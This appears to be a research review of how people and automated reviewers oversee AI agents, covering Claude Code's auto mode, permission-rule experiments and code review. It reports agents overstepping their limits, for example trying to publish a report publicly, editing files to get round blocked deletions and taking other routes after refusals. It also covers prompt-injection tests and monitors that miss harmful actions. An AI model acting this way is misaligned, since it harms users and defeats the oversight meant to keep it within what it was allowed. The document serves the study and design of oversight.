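The organisation first runs a pilot. For each pilot task, it picks one of the possible thresholds at random and runs the workflow until an answer passes or the rounds run out. An expert judges each answer that passes. For every combination of threshold and round limit, the organisation calculates the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were 5%. With no errors in R answers, that probability is 0.95 to the power of R. The organisation approves the combinations for which the probability is low enough and uses the approved combination that automates the most tasks. If it can't approve any, experts keep all the work.

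When an organisation tests many combinations, a bad one may pass by luck, so each has to meet a stricter standard. With only one combination, 45 correct answers in a row would give 90% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. Cho and Sun tested 30 combinations, and under their method a rule that allows all ten rounds may need 88. This stricter standard gives at least a 90% chance that the chosen rule stays within the limit, however the two models work internally.

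They tried this on 8,495 questions about financial reports. Ten rounds of revision raised accuracy from 54% to 89%, which was still too low to release every answer. A rule that released an answer after three or five consecutive scores of at least 0.90 or 0.95 automated 77–87% of questions, but 5.7–8.2% of the released answers were wrong. With 5,000 expert judgments, Cho and Sun's method automated 24% of new questions on average and had an error rate of about 1.2%.

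With 1,000 judgments, it automated only 2.5% of questions on average, because it approved nothing in 27 of 30 repetitions and a rule that automated 25% of questions in the other three. With 5,000 judgments, it approved the same rule in 29 of 30 repetitions. The additional judgments provided enough evidence to use the AI, without improving it. But if judging an answer takes as long as answering the question, the organisation would have to process about 20,000 more questions before it saved any time.

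Cho and Sun also prove that no method can avoid this effort altogether. Let Δ be the gap between the permitted error rate and the system's true one. The number of expert judgments needed is at least on the order of:

[log(1/δ) + log(1/η)] / Δ²

Here δ is the accepted risk of approving an unsafe rule, and η is the accepted risk of failing to reach a chosen level of automation. With a 5% error limit, a system that is wrong 4% of the time needs roughly four times as many judgments as one that is wrong 3% of the time. In simulations with a 10% limit, the number of judgments needed rose from 600 to 16,300 as the gap between the error rate and the limit shrank from five percentage points to one.

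The proof compares two systems that behave identically except that one's error rate is just below the limit and the other's is just above it. Running the AI more often can't tell them apart, because that shows only how often answers pass the automatic check, and only expert judgments reveal which answers are wrong.

The guarantee holds only while the models and the mix of tasks stay the same, so a platform would have to repeat the pilot after a model update or a change in what people post. The case study took its "expert judgments" from the dataset's answer key, which the researchers corrected with help from an AI tool, and involved no working analysts.

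### Letting people choose where a model may act alone

All these rules rely on a score from the software. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, instead let people decide which kinds of comment a model could handle. They recruited 240 crowdworkers, most of whom chose keywords after seeing how the model classified comments containing them. The model could then report only comments that contained one of those words and that it classified as toxic. Other participants wrote rules like those volunteer moderators on Reddit already use, which report every comment containing a given word.

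Lai and colleagues tested the model, which was trained on Wikipedia comments, on both Wikipedia and Reddit. It did much worse on Reddit, where only 58% of the comments it rated at least 93% likely to be toxic actually were. Raising the threshold was therefore not enough to make it reliable there. When the team tried a version of the model on a Reddit forum, the moderators asked them to shut it down because of its false alarms.

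On both sites, a larger share of the reported comments were toxic when the model was limited to people's keywords than when it worked alone. On Wikipedia, the combination also did better than the simple keyword rules, since the model could detect, for example, when "you" was part of an insult. On Reddit, it did no better than the rules, partly because some slurs were such reliable signs of toxicity that reporting every comment with those words worked just as well.

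Showing people how the model worked did not improve their choices. One group saw a list of the words that most often influenced the model. They produced keywords faster, but on Reddit their rules were less precise than those of people working without the model. Many chose a common swear word from the list, although Reddit users often swear without attacking anyone.

This evidence is early and comes from an older model and amateurs who mostly wrote about ten rules each. Lai and colleagues measured how many reports were correct and how many comments the rules covered, but not what share of all toxic comments was caught. Experienced moderators would probably choose better keywords. They could also check a random sample of the model's decisions under each keyword before letting the model act alone, but the experiment did not test this.

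## Coding agents: human approval compared with an automated reviewer

Unlike content moderators, who review posts as a job, programmers who use a coding agent have to review its actions in the middle of other work, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user for approval before every file change and every shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). In 2026, Anthropic handed most of these decisions to an automated reviewer, a second AI model that allows or blocks the agent's actions. Anthropic also tested people and the reviewer on the same dangerous commands.

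### How auto mode works

Programmers who were tired of approving commands already had two alternatives. They could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, but a sandbox takes work to set up and interferes with tasks that need a network. They could also turn off the permission checks, which is unsafe in most situations. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, an option between the two, as a preview for customers on one plan (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Newer versions of the software use it by default on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

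Many actions never reach the reviewer. Claude Code first applies any rules the user has set for particular commands. It then allows actions that only read files and most edits inside the project folder, which developers can inspect and undo later. The reviewer checks the rest, mainly shell commands and anything that uses the network.

For each action, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something harmful, or the output of earlier commands, which might contain hostile instructions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the reviewer did worse at catching overreach (actions that go beyond what the user asked for) when it had this material. But without it, the reviewer can lack facts it needs, such as who owns a computing job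 that the agent cancels by number.

By default, the reviewer blocks actions such as sending sensitive data to outside services, releasing software to customers, changing shared infrastructure and permanently deleting files that existed before the session. In one case at Anthropic, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. The reviewer blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

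Users can lift most blocks by asking for the exact action. Anthropic's configuration guide says that a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the history of shared code, but a request to overwrite a particular branch does. A few blocks, including the one on leaking data, stay in place whatever the user says in the conversation.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action.

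### What 1,053 testers caught

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers hired through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Once per session, the software replaced the text of an ordinary approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Anthropic then ran auto mode on the same commands.

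The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reported that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that people had approved, while people refused six that the reviewer had allowed. The other two groups follow by subtraction:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
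| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If an objection from either the human or the automated reviewer had been enough to stop a command, 943 dangerous commands would have been stopped, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the automated reviewer would have stopped alone. If each session had involved 50 prompts, people would have answered more than 52,000 prompts to catch six more dangerous commands.

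People were also less likely to catch the dangerous commands that the automated reviewer missed, which is where a second check would have helped. They refused 15% of the dangerous commands the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it allowed (six of 116). If their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some dangerous commands probably look harmless to both people and the reviewer.

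People's catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's stayed level. This decline is much steeper than that of Mackworth's radar watchers, which was 10 percent in half an hour. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random, so part of the decline may reflect which testers were still answering. Those who clicked through prompts quickly would have been more likely to reach the fiftieth.

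Approval fatigue also explains only a small part of the result. If every tester had kept up the early catch rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143. Even testers who had seen few prompts missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so human approval would still be a weak check if a product asked for it less often.

The 13.6% figure may not hold for working programmers. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they probably had less reason to be careful than someone working on a live product. But they also met a dangerous command in every session. Such commands are far rarer in ordinary work, and people tend to miss more of what they seldom see.

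The reviewer's 89% may also overstate how well it would do in everyday use. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, and because they replaced the agent's real proposals, many were presumably unrelated to the task. That should make them easier to catch than an agent's own overreach, which often looks like a reasonable next step. Anthropic was also testing its own product. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands its reviewer blocked in the study.

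### Approval fatigue in ordinary use

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex. The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it. If only one command in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. People also have more reasons to reject a plan, and may reject a safe one because they dislike its approach.

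Users' settings are better evidence that people want to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. So for many users, auto mode replaced very little checking.

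Independent surveys suggest that inattention is common even among careful programmers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among everyone else, which is not a significant difference.

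Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

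In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that constant approvals defeat "the point of being faster". These are self-reports, so people probably pay less attention than they say. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment in which everyday users explicitly approved most of the overreach that occurred.

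Some prompts can't be judged even by a careful, well-rested reviewer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to run everything without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a prompt may show only a script's name when the danger is in its contents. Listing the files about to change might help. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve several risky kinds of action without close review, though the survey can't show whether one habit led to the other.

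### Two field comparisons that were not randomised

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, drawn from customers who had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

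Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different work. People may prefer manual approval when they work on live systems, where mistakes are more serious, and that alone could produce a gap in auto mode's favour. But auto mode sessions are probably longer, which gives the agent more chances to do damage and could bias the comparison against auto mode.

The figures also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though harm was equally common in both. Auto mode might well lead to more flags, for instance if a blocked dangerous action counted as suspicious. Anthropic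 did not publish the number of sessions flagged in each mode, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Anthropic's productivity figure has a similar weakness. On its Team and Enterprise plans, people who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review), but early adopters may already have been more active programmers. Some increase is plausible, since an agent that doesn't wait for approval can keep working overnight, but a count of pull requests doesn't measure code quality. The company could settle much of this by giving auto mode to randomly chosen teams, as US veterans' hospitals did with colonoscopy software.

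### False blocks and independent tests

In March, Anthropic published how often the automated reviewer blocks ordinary actions and how often it lets real overreach through. A quick first pass, tuned to flag actions readily, blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's employees. Only flagged actions go to a slower second pass, where the model reasons before deciding. Adding the second pass reduced false blocks to 0.4% but raised the share of real overreach that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

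The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

False blocks matter partly because 20 of them return the session to manual approval. That would happen after about 5,000 harmless actions that need review if the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, and after about 54 if it wrongly blocked 37%.

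A rate of 37% is not hypothetical. Two independent studies used AmPermBench, a set of 128 software-operations tasks that Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, designed to be ambiguous. A user might ask the agent to delete old files, for example, without saying whose. Both studies found far more errors of both kinds than Anthropic had:

| Test of Claude Code's reviewer | Harmful or out-of-scope actions missed | Correct actions blocked |
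|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: real overreach and ordinary work | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not applicable |
| Anthropic: planted dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues: ambiguous requests | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Yang and colleagues: ambiguous requests | 54% | 37% |

The last row comes from *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested a newer version. The reviewer blocked 11 of 24 out-of-scope actions (46%) and 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%). Chance could explain that difference, so there is no good evidence that the reviewer could distinguish them on these tasks. The reviewers in two rival products, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, missed 93% and 80% of their own agents' out-of-scope actions, respectively.

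Ji and colleagues point out that their results don't contradict Anthropic's, because the tasks were so different. They also found that 93 of the 253 actions that changed something never reached the reviewer, because they were edits to files inside the project. Agents that could not find the expected command for deleting something often edited a file to get the same result. Counting these edits, 81.0% of harmful actions went through. Anthropic still exempts most edits inside the project from review, so improving the reviewer's judgement would not close this gap in coverage.

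Yang and colleagues traced most of the misses to missing information. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, the rule that the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in the output of earlier commands. The reviewer had no way to know that the user meant only their own files. The team then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete and in which project. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's reviewer now missed 8% instead of 67%, and false blocks fell from 42% to 2%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because the team ran the reviewer again, and its decisions vary.)

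The added sentence helped the agents even more. When the three agents repeated the tasks from the beginning with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. Claude Code completed 94% of the tasks correctly, up from 25%. Real users would probably see a smaller benefit, because the researchers took the limits from the answer key, while a user has to think of them in advance and may leave some out.

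Using a stronger model did not make up for lacking this information. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's reviewer a more capable model, it missed only one of the 24 out-of-scope actions instead of ten. But the new model refused every request that reached the second pass, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134, a problem that the catch rate alone would not reveal.

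### Deliberate attacks

An agent can also do harm by following instructions that someone has hidden in a web page or file, a technique called prompt injection. Anthropic paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test 72 such attacks ten times each. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, according to Anthropic, but only 0.09% succeeded even with permission checks switched off. Nearly all of the protection therefore came from the models' own resistance, and the test shows little about the reviewer. OpenAI's model in Codex was more vulnerable, and the automated reviewer had a larger effect there, reducing the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

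Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more facts, such as whether a code repository was public. The share of attacks the reviewer missed then fell from 12% to 7%, and it also missed fewer of the attacks that Anthropic had never seen. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that reviewers often fail because they lack information.

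Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), he still asks for more independent confirmation, and doubts that any reviewer could stop an attack in which the agent has an apparently good reason to install harmful software. He would rather limit what an agent can reach, so that a successful attack can do little damage.

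### Which actions a person should still approve

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In March, it wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action. The tester study suggests that few people do, but it doesn't show how well a programmer would judge a handful of serious changes to a system they know.

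That programmer gave the instructions, and so often knows facts that a hired tester working on unfamiliar code does not, such as who owns a file or which project the instructions refer to. Most of the misses in Yang and colleagues' experiment depended on such facts. The six commands that only people caught may therefore understate what a person can add on their own project. Neither AmPermBench study measured how many out-of-scope actions the user would have stopped.

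In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when their instructions were ambiguous. Auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, so it does little about ambiguity. The answer to a question at the start of a task, such as whose files the agent may delete, could supply the missing limit for every later action. Yang and colleagues did not measure how often agents would need to ask, or how long the questions would take.

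Users can also require human approval for particular commands and leave the rest to the reviewer. Anthropic's guide uses the example of requiring approval before the agent sends code to a shared repository. The rule matches commands by their opening words, so the agent can bypass it unintentionally by writing the same command differently. A separate script that inspects the whole command is more reliable. For actions that should never happen, the guide recommends a ban, which applies before the reviewer is consulted.

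## Everyday assistants: rules set in advance compared with asking each time

Programmers can ban a command because they know which commands are dangerous. AI assistants now also send email, book travel and read bank records for people who have never used a command line. These people need rules in plain language, such as "never delete anything" or "ask me before spending money". A standing rule covers every later action of the same type, so it could spare the user many prompts.

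Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people who write permission rules in advance stop more overreach than people who are asked to approve each action. The people who wrote rules stopped less overreach, mainly because most of their rules told the assistant to ask them.

### Yan's experiment

Yan recruited American adults online in August 2026, excluded anyone who worked in the software industry, and analysed the results of 113 people. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. In the other seven, the assistant overreached by trying to phone the airport, buy $12 travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old timesheet, post publicly about the trip, read the user's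 bank transactions, and read the user's private messages.

In the approval group (34 people), participants allowed or denied each of the 18 actions. In the reviewer group (44), an AI model had sorted the actions beforehand, letting eight run and passing ten to the participant. In the rules group (35), participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

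| | Approval group | Reviewer group | Rules group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% (142 of 238) | 54% (166 of 308) | 40% (97 of 245) |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the approval group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the reviewer group (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. False blocks were uncommon. In the approval group, 94% of required actions went through, compared with 97% in the reviewer group, and the rate was also high in the rules group.

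Yan assigned people at random at first, but later recruited more people for the rules group only. The later recruitment doesn't seem to explain the result, because the gaps were larger among the 94 people from the randomised stage, at 25.0 and 19.0 points. However, only 16 of those 94 people were in the rules group.

The rules also saved less effort than might be expected from the number of prompts. People in the rules group saw about seven fewer prompts than those in the approval group, but their own rules removed only about two of these. The other five were for actions outside the categories. Writing the rules took roughly 31 seconds. After adjustment, the rules group took 12.9 seconds less in total than the approval group, with a confidence interval from 46.3 seconds less to 20.6 seconds more. Yan expects the savings to accumulate, since people write the rules once. At the same pace, a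 second day like this one would take the rules group about 45 seconds less than the approval group.

### Why the rules blocked so little

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, though it may look like a cautious compromise.

The 35 people in this group faced a total of 245 overreach actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. In total, 148 overreach actions went through, most of them because a participant approved the prompt.

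People in the rules group approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the approval group and 46% in the reviewer group. They had the highest approval rate for each of the seven actions. This may be because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so saw no prompt. But that can't explain the whole gap, because the rules group blocked less overreach even when its automatic blocks are counted.

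Yan's data can't show what else made people more willing to approve. The written rules may have made them feel protected already. Seeing fewer prompts is a less likely cause, since the reviewer group saw about as few and refused more. Participants in all three groups reported a high level of control, so people's sense of control is a poor guide to how much overreach they stop.

Some of the approvals may also have been sensible. Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's tasks did not call for it, even if the user might welcome it. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked about phoning the airport said yes, and many travellers would be glad of the call. Other approvals look more like lapses or changes of mind. In 56 cases, participants were asked to approve a kind of action that they had said before the task the assistant should never take, and they approved it in 24.

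### What firmer rules might achieve

Participants wrote very few firm rules, so this result doesn't show that such rules would fail. The experiment compared three complete designs and didn't require anyone to choose between "allow" and "never". When people did choose "never", the rule stopped every overreach action it covered.

Both actions in the private information category were overreach, so a "never" rule there would have blocked no required actions, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. If everyone had chosen it and kept their other choices the same, the group would have blocked 36 more overreach actions, raising its blocking rate from 40% to 54%, about the same as the reviewer group's.

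In the other three categories, Yan's counts imply that participants wrote six "never" rules, which blocked 11 overreach actions and 11 required ones. For example, a ban on spending stops the assistant from buying an unwanted lounge pass, but also from paying for the ride to the airport.

People seem to have recognised this problem. Before the task, Yan asked participants about two examples from each category. In 66 cases, a participant answered the two differently, and in 53 of those, the participant then chose "ask" for the category. Narrower rules, such as "allow payments under $40 for things I requested", might let people settle more decisions in advance.

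A study of more specific requests gives some support for this. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people whether an assistant could share particular pieces of data with particular tools. Participants chose "always" 33.8% of the time and "never" 10.7%, so about 45% of their answers were firm, compared with 19% of the rules in Yan's experiment. The share of "always" answers ranged from 22% for finance to 56% for entertainment. But the two studies also differed in other ways, and firm answers weren't always good ones. Nearly all participants agreed at least once to share data that the task did not need.

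To apply a firm rule, an assistant also has to recognise the actions it covers. Yan's participants used categories that had been checked by hand, but a real assistant would have to sort thousands of tools made by different companies. Yan built a program that does this with an AI model and tested it on 120 tools, many of them deliberately ambiguous or high-stakes. In a simulation of "never" rules, it missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

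If the sorting is reliable, a rule about consequences has an advantage over refusing one action at a time. A programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and took another route, and the programmer could not tell whether it was still complying with the refusals. A ban on deleting files would apply whichever route the agent took.

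### Why these people caught more than the coding testers

Yan's approval group stopped 60% of overreach. In a test of a coding agent, 1,053 testers each faced one dangerous command, and 13.6% of them stopped it. No study has compared the two situations directly, so the reasons given below for the difference are hypotheses.

One possible explanation is **the base rate**, since people miss more of what they rarely see. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, while the testers met one dangerous command in a session that could run past 50 prompts. But Yan's groups don't show this pattern. Overreach made up 70% of the reviewer group's prompts and 39% of the approval group's, yet the reviewer group refused slightly less of the overreach. Perhaps frequency matters only when overreach is much rarer than this.

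**Session length** probably explains less. Yan's participants spent only about two minutes on their decisions, but the coding testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

Plain descriptions may have helped, since "Read your recent bank transactions" is easier to judge than a line of code. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) varied what people saw while keeping half of all requests harmful. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor, a request that doesn't look wrong on its own.

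Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests. With a conventional short prompt, they approved 55.0% of the harmful ones. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. Also stating the combined result, such as that the file came from raw invoices, reduced it to 24.2%, though this last improvement could be due to chance. People took about twice as long to judge the fuller prompts and approved slightly fewer harmless requests. Better prompts can make a large difference. But people with the short prompt still caught 45% of the harmful requests, over three times the coding testers' rate, so poor descriptions are unlikely to fully explain why the coding testers caught so few.

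The kind of harm also differed. Anyone can understand an unwanted purchase, while the danger of a shell command may be clear only to a specialist. But most of the overreach in Yan's study was mild, which should have made people less inclined to refuse it.

Attention is another possible explanation. Yan's participants only had to supervise, and had just answered questions about whether an assistant should do things they hadn't asked for. The coding testers were doing other work and did not know what the study measured.

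An experiment could separate these explanations by measuring how often people refuse a single target action and changing one thing at a time around it:

- The earlier prompts include either several overreach actions or none.
- The target comes either early or late in the session.
- The prompt shows either a plain sentence or the raw command.
- The harm is either an everyday one, such as a purchase, or a technical one, such as deleting a database.
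- The participant either only supervises or has other work to do.

If researchers assigned each of these at random and independently, every participant would count towards all five comparisons. With about 780 participants, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the catch rate from 40% to 50%. Testing whether the causes reinforce each other would require considerably more participants.

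### What existing assistants offer

In *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. They looked for three qualities in the proposals: permissions that take little effort to set, rules with a precise formal definition, and enforcement by ordinary code, since an AI model may decide the same case differently each time. Eleven or twelve proposals addressed each quality, but none achieved all three.

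The commercial agents mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked users to approve every action that needed permission, and they couldn't grant permission in advance. Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions in its agent mode, which operates a remote browser. The Claude chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting, but it sometimes approved actions itself, such as creating a draft email, without telling the user.

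People also need to change their rules as they learn what an assistant does. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users revise or withdraw a permission. Commercial agents generally did better, though Claude Cowork did not let users withdraw an existing session's access to a folder.

Anthropic moved further towards automated review in October 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. However, its published safety results cover only Claude Code. Yan's reviewer gives a small indication of how automated review might work for everyday tasks. It flagged all seven overreach actions, and users then approved 46% of them. If it had blocked what it flagged, as auto mode does, it would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 required actions, including the airport ride. These 18 scripted actions are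 too few to show much about its general accuracy.

### Hedwig: learning when to ask

An agent could learn from users' decisions when to ask, so that they don't have to choose between a fixed rule and constant prompts. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that does this. Developers can still set firm limits, such as a ban on changing a particular folder, and ordinary code enforces them. A statistical model scores every other proposed action using 13 features, including the size of the change, how risky that type of change is, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar ones.

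In a demonstration, Hedwig let actions that scored above 0.90 go ahead silently. It also let those between 0.20 and 0.90 go ahead, but listed them in a summary for the developer to inspect afterwards. It stopped to prompt the developer only about actions that scored below 0.20. Each decision by the developer adjusts the model, so several approvals of changes to one file make a prompt about that file less likely. Developers can also withdraw trust from one area, such as changes to the program's public interface, without erasing the rest of what Hedwig has learned.

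Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive. They gave it 20 made-up decisions from each, repeated three times, and then had it carry out two small programming tasks with 11 changes in total. Another AI model judged that the cautious developer would want to be asked about four of the changes and the permissive one about none. Hedwig asked the cautious developer about six, including those four, and the permissive one about four. Claude Code, working from written instructions, asked the cautious developer about only two of the four and didn't ask the permissive one about any changes.

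Tests with simulated users can show that the mechanism works as designed, since different histories led to different numbers of prompts. They can also reveal faults with little effort, such as the four needless interruptions of a developer who had approved nearly everything. But each condition was run only once, so even these counts might not repeat.

An invented developer can't get tired, misread a command or approve something to meet a deadline. So the test can't show whether Hedwig would help real people catch more harmful actions, or whether fewer prompts would make them read the remaining ones more carefully. The test also treats every approval as a preference. Salerno and colleagues warn against this because programmers may approve familiar requests out of habit or haste.

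Hedwig treats an approval rate of at least 90% as a sign that a developer wants fewer interruptions. Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, so many would meet that threshold whether they trusted the agent or were approving prompts without much thought. Hedwig also records how carefully a developer reviews changes, which might help distinguish trust from inattention, but the simulation could not test this on real behaviour.

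Data from real people is a better starting point. The model that Wu and colleagues built from their data-sharing study predicted participants' choices with 85.1% accuracy, or 66.9% when it had no data on a person's earlier decisions. But accurate predictions do not necessarily protect people, because a model trained on the choices of people who share too much will also share too much on their behalf.

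Yan suggests keeping the user's agreement as a separate step. If someone repeatedly approves messages to the same person, the assistant could propose a rule allowing those messages and keep asking about new recipients. The user would then deliberately approve a narrow rule, so the assistant would not have to infer it from a series of clicks. To test this, researchers could assign real users to suggested rules, a system like Hedwig or ordinary prompts for several weeks, plant the same harmless imitations of overreach in each group, and count how many get through.

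## Reviewing an agent's finished work

Approval prompts and "ask" rules interrupt people while the agent is working. Reviewing the finished work once avoids most of these interruptions, but the reviewer has to find mistakes in work they did not do, often without any sign that something is wrong.

### Defects that passed the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people, mostly intermediate programmers, complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code with a silent defect in two, and code that visibly failed in two. Before handing over their work, participants had to pass a set of automatic tests whose contents they couldn't see. The code with silent defects passed, but the visibly failing code did not, and a comment explained what was wrong. The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered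 only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). The researchers say that participants readily identified the visible failures, but give no rate. The study's design made noticing them likely, since nobody could move on until the tests passed.

On the tasks with silent defects, participants' confidence that their final code met every requirement averaged 4.13 out of 5. It was 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained. The researchers don't report confidence for the other two conditions, so the study can't show whether a silent defect made people any less sure than correct code did. Confidence was also a poor guide to which defects people had missed:

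| Task | Silent defect | Defects fixed | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Back-to-back classes count as overlapping | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Someone who attends two classes appears in only one | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's current status | The first reading listed counts, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | A member's first listed request counts, not their earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
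| Merge duplicate tags | "HIIT" and "hiit" stay separate | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total each member's charges | Refunds have no effect | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

### Checks that could not expose the defect

In the billing task, the function should add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored refunds too. These three tests, with invented amounts, show why it was possible to check the code and learn nothing:

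| Test | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| $50 approved | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $20 cancelled | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $50 refunded | $0 | $50 |

The test with a cancelled charge is sensible because the task's requirements include cancellations, but only the test with a refund exposes the defect. Nine of 12 people fixed it. In the class-times task, a test had to include one class starting at the exact minute another ended to expose the defect, and only one of 12 people fixed it.

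Few participants skipped checking altogether. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond the compulsory tests. The 43 failures break down as follows:

- In six, the participant relied on the compulsory tests alone.
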